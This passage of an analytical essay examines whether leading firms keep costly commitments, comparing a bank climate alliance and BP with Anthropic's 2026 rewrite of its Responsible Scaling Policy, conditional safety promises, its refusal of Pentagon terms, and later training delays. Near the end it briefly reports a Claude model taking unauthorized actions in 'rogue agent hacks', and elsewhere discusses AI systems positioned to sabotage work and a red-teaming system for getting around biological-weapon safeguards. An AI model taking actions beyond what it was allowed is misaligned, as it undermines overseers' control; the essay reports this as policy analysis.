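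Anthropic's lobbying is a weaker explanation. The company cautiously supported SB 1047, which failed, and endorsed SB 53 the next year, which passed. But the bill changed more than Anthropic's position did, since SB 53 no longer let a court decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. Newsom also had a report from his own advisers recommending transparency. This fits Leicht's suspicion that SB 53 would have succeeded without Anthropic's endorsement, though the endorsement may have made it easier for Newsom to sign a bill that much of the industry disliked. The election money can't explain any of the three texts, because nearly all the spending came after they were finished.

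Opposition from other companies probably had more effect on how strict the American laws were. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would both have prohibited unreasonably dangerous releases. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after most leading developers opposed it, and Hochul had the prohibition removed from the RAISE Act. Both governors may have had their own doubts, since each had reasons to protect a valuable local industry, but most of the companies got the outcome they preferred.

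Public events best explain why governments acted at all. No AI disaster comparable to Bhopal or Three Mile Island preceded these laws. The nearest equivalent was the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which made general-purpose AI a political issue and led the European Parliament to press for rules on it. Mythos had a similar effect on the American government in 2026. Frontier companies caused both events by building something new, so being at the frontier did influence policy, though mostly through what the technology could do.

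The frameworks may have preempted stricter regulation, but they did not prevent regulation altogether, contrary to what a simple reading of the preemption model might suggest. By 2025, legislators who wanted to act on catastrophic risk could write an existing practice into law, which was easier than passing a limit on what companies could release. Nobody can tell how many of them would have held out for such a limit if the companies had published nothing.

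## Does a leader keep its standard when it becomes costly?

Two prominent climate commitments, one by a group of banks and one by an oil company, collapsed within five years. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, but in the same week it refused to drop two other limits despite heavy pressure from the American government.

### How the banks' climate alliance fell apart

Forty-three banks founded the UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. By 2024 the alliance had more than 140 members.

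In October 2022, 19 Republican state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. All six stayed for another two years. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, Goldman Sachs left on 6 December, and the other five had left by 7 January 2025. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley, which were among those five, had been founding members.

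Canada's big banks left within weeks, and several Japanese banks followed in March. In April the remaining members dropped the requirement to align their lending with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, but banks kept leaving. HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS in August. Barclays said that with most global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work. In October 2025 the members voted to close it.

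Membership had become riskier politically and legally, though cutting emissions had not suddenly become more expensive. The risk rose partly because opponents argued that banks acting together on fossil fuels were breaking competition law. Each departure also left the remaining members more exposed, so banks that might have stayed in a large group had a reason to leave as it shrank.

Leaving was also easy because a bank that had changed little to join had few changes to reverse. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez studied bank lending in 19 European countries and found that banks with climate commitments did not cut their lending to polluting industries more than other banks did.

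### BP's retreat from its climate targets

BP made a costlier promise in August 2020, when it pledged to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030 and raise low-carbon investment tenfold, to about $5 billion a year. Oil prices had collapsed during the pandemic, so giving up some production looked cheap.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 pushed up oil and gas prices. In February 2023, after a year of record profits, BP reduced the planned cut in output to 25%, and its shares rose about 8% that day. Two years later, with the activist investor Elliott holding a large stake, BP dropped the plan to cut output. It raised oil and gas spending to about $10 billion a year and cut more than $5 billion a year from its planned spending on the energy transition.

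Among BP's largest rivals, ExxonMobil and Chevron never promised to shrink their output, and Shell loosened its climate targets in 2023 and 2024. BP was like a company that adopts a safeguard alone, because competitors could supply whatever oil it chose not to sell. BP first abandoned its output target, which cost the most once prices rose.

### What had Anthropic promised about pausing?

Anthropic presented the early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company would pause if a model approached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready.

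The promise had an exception, which Anthropic widened in 2024. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing on an imminent global catastrophe. The October 2024 version let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to make the case for regulation to the US government.

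Anthropic also narrowed a security standard shortly before having to meet it. According to its change log, in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its next security level had to stop, and it put that level into effect the same month.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its latest model did not cross a threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had made the risk of misaligned models acceptable. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy removed that threshold.

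### What replaced the promise?

Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out both for four kinds of danger:

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep current protections or improve them | Show that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
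| Help with new types of such weapon | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Show the same for well-funded attackers, probably with security against state hackers |
| AI systems in a position to sabotage important work | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | Show that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely |
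| AI that greatly speeds up research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test models' alignment and publish the findings | Show that neither top-tier states nor malicious insiders could use the models for a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

Anthropic's duties are mostly to do work and report on it, while the recommendations require a result. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, but it expects to meet some of them anyway.

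Version 3 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model largely because competitors' models are just as dangerous, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission.

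### Was Anthropic right to change the policy?

Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot control the total risk. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It also said that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for any company acting alone, and cited the research organization RAND, which had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

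Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, goes further and regards the new policy as better in its own right. He thinks the old one gave staff a reason to conclude that a model was below a danger threshold, because they knew that declaring it above one could force a ruinous pause. He also thinks people work harder towards an ambitious but achievable goal than towards one that looks hopeless.

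A pause might not have worked as a warning. Karnofsky expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. Pausing then could look like a false alarm and help competitors raise money and recruit. He accepts that Anthropic let people believe its promise was more binding than it was. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, which counts against the idea that Anthropic rushed the change through to avoid the threshold it was approaching.

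Critics reply that the promise was meant to create the pressure Karnofsky describes. A commitment that requires no sacrifice when the danger arrives can't restrain anybody. Some also complained that Anthropic had received credit for a binding promise for more than two years, and they now trust its other commitments less.

Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, were at first rather negative but became more positive. They think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also think a real pause would have been a credible alarm, and would have drawn more attention than a report in which Anthropic describes the risk as unacceptable and then justifies a release. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

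Critics fault Anthropic for not doing more on its own. For example, it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or required the board to approve the release of very capable models. They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation. It has since proposed federal legislation, which answers part of that complaint.

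Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had, which is the strongest point in its favour. But it gave up its promise to add stronger ones later, including security against state hackers. That promise required little of the company in 2023, when the models that would trigger it were years away.

### Later versions and the response of rivals

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and then gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological weapons, which had covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams. The threshold now covers models that can stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is more precise but may be harder to reach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*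 (2026) keeps this wording in the July version. Version 3.4 was still current in December.

The non-binding goals have had some effect. Anthropic completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards in October, almost three months before the target date, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The system had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program, which rewards people for finding such flaws. This supports Karnofsky's view of achievable goals, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success.

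Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The clearest conditional promises from the company's main rivals predate version 3. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

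Version 3 can't have caused either of these, but Anthropic's broader exception of October 2024 came before both. Rivals may have copied the leader's exception along with its safeguards. They may also have taken the idea from METR, which had recommended such a clause in 2023.

### Can a conditional promise hold a standard up?

In the earlier example of a race for a prize worth 800, each company expected 400 if both used a safeguard. A company that used it alone expected 240, and its rival 560. Suppose that if either company drops the safeguard, each also loses 100 through the greater risk of an accident. The leader's expected earnings are then:

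| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps it | 400 | 140 |
| Leader drops it | 460 | 300 |

If the rival would keep the safeguard regardless, the leader gains 60 by dropping it. If the rival would quickly drop it too, the leader does better to keep it, because dropping it would leave the leader with 300 instead of 400. A promise to keep the safeguard only if the other firm does can therefore protect a standard that an unconditional promise would leave open to exploitation.

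The same promise can also cause the standard to collapse. Once one company drops the safeguard, or appears to have dropped it, the other expects to earn 140 if it keeps the safeguard and 300 if it drops it too. Once both have dropped it, each earns 300, and neither would gain by restoring it alone.

Karnofsky doubts that the race fits this kind of model, because some developers would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the example, a company that doesn't believe in the extra accident risk expects 560 if it drops the safeguard alone and 400 if the leader follows. Even if the leader follows, the company expects to be no worse off than if it had kept the safeguard, so the leader's threat to follow has no effect.

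OpenAI attached conditions to its provision that make a collapse less likely. Before adjusting its requirements, it would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Public acknowledgement matters most because it gives outsiders a chance to object. But OpenAI makes these judgements itself, and one careless developer is enough to trigger the provision.

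Version 3 changed Anthropic's default when it is unsure about its rivals. Under the old policy, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, and Anthropic can't yet match them.

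Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, where restraint puts a leader at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it faces. A third promise is easier to apply. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

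### The limits Anthropic kept

The US Department of Defense, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published version 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave the company until the end of the week to drop the exceptions.

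Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. The company later told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

Anthropic also gained from the refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the two limits. The race to the top depends on this kind of reward from customers and skilled staff.

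Anthropic's rival xAI had already accepted the department's terms. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the deadline, and Altman said it contained the same two prohibitions, although it also allowed all lawful uses. After a public backlash, he conceded that the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added stronger wording on surveillance. Anthropic's stand seems to have improved OpenAI's contract slightly, but it did not stop OpenAI from taking the work.

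Anthropic sued and kept its two limits. In March, a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures as probable retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

These limits outlasted the promise to pause because they were specific and Anthropic could keep them without slowing its model training. The contract itself was also small next to the company's revenue, but the threatened loss of other customers was not, so Anthropic was willing to risk a great deal of money. That fits Zarkesh's account, in which falling behind is the hardest sacrifice for the company.

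### What it costs to stay in front

By late 2026, Anthropic's own research had become part of the danger the company was trying to manage. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The speedup was smaller when METR included other companies' models, which may mean that Anthropic was speeding up more than the industry as a whole.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic did not think any current model had met the threshold, so it based this claim on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. The threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic calculates that if models' effective scale would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would make it grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

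Nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, it reached the kind of situation the promise was for. The old policy would have required much stronger safeguards or a pause at a similar threshold, unless Anthropic had used its exception. Reaching the threshold now triggers the plans for security, logging and testing, but Anthropic has no duty to slow down.

Slowing down would also conflict with Anthropic's business plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing as saying that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI, and concludes that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own. This is some of the best evidence that a leader adds to the race, because Anthropic was telling investors that its success depended on the process its safety policy treats as a serious danger. The filing doesn't show how fast rivals would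 have moved without Anthropic.

Several safety researchers have broken with the company over this. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab.

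Yet Anthropic has slowed down since dropping its promise to do so. After two incidents in late July, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions, it paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks. It was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares the two. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure it against theft and improve its alignment. He called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

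The delay counts against Mowshowitz's prediction, but it is small compared with the acceleration. At double the old pace, a company makes twelve weeks' worth of progress in six. A complete six-week halt would cancel the extra progress from only six weeks of faster work, and Anthropic did not halt everything. It did move dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. Investors had rewarded BP for retreating, but Anthropic's rise suggests that they do not always punish restraint, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

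Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day waiting period. As in version 3, the company asks the whole industry to do more than it will do alone.

Some of its own staff think even this is too little. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that many employees at both firms doubted their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and that some wanted training to stop. Others were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that restricting a model to internal use would not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. A model kept internal can still speed up the research that produces its successor, and fewer outsiders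 could notice its flaws.
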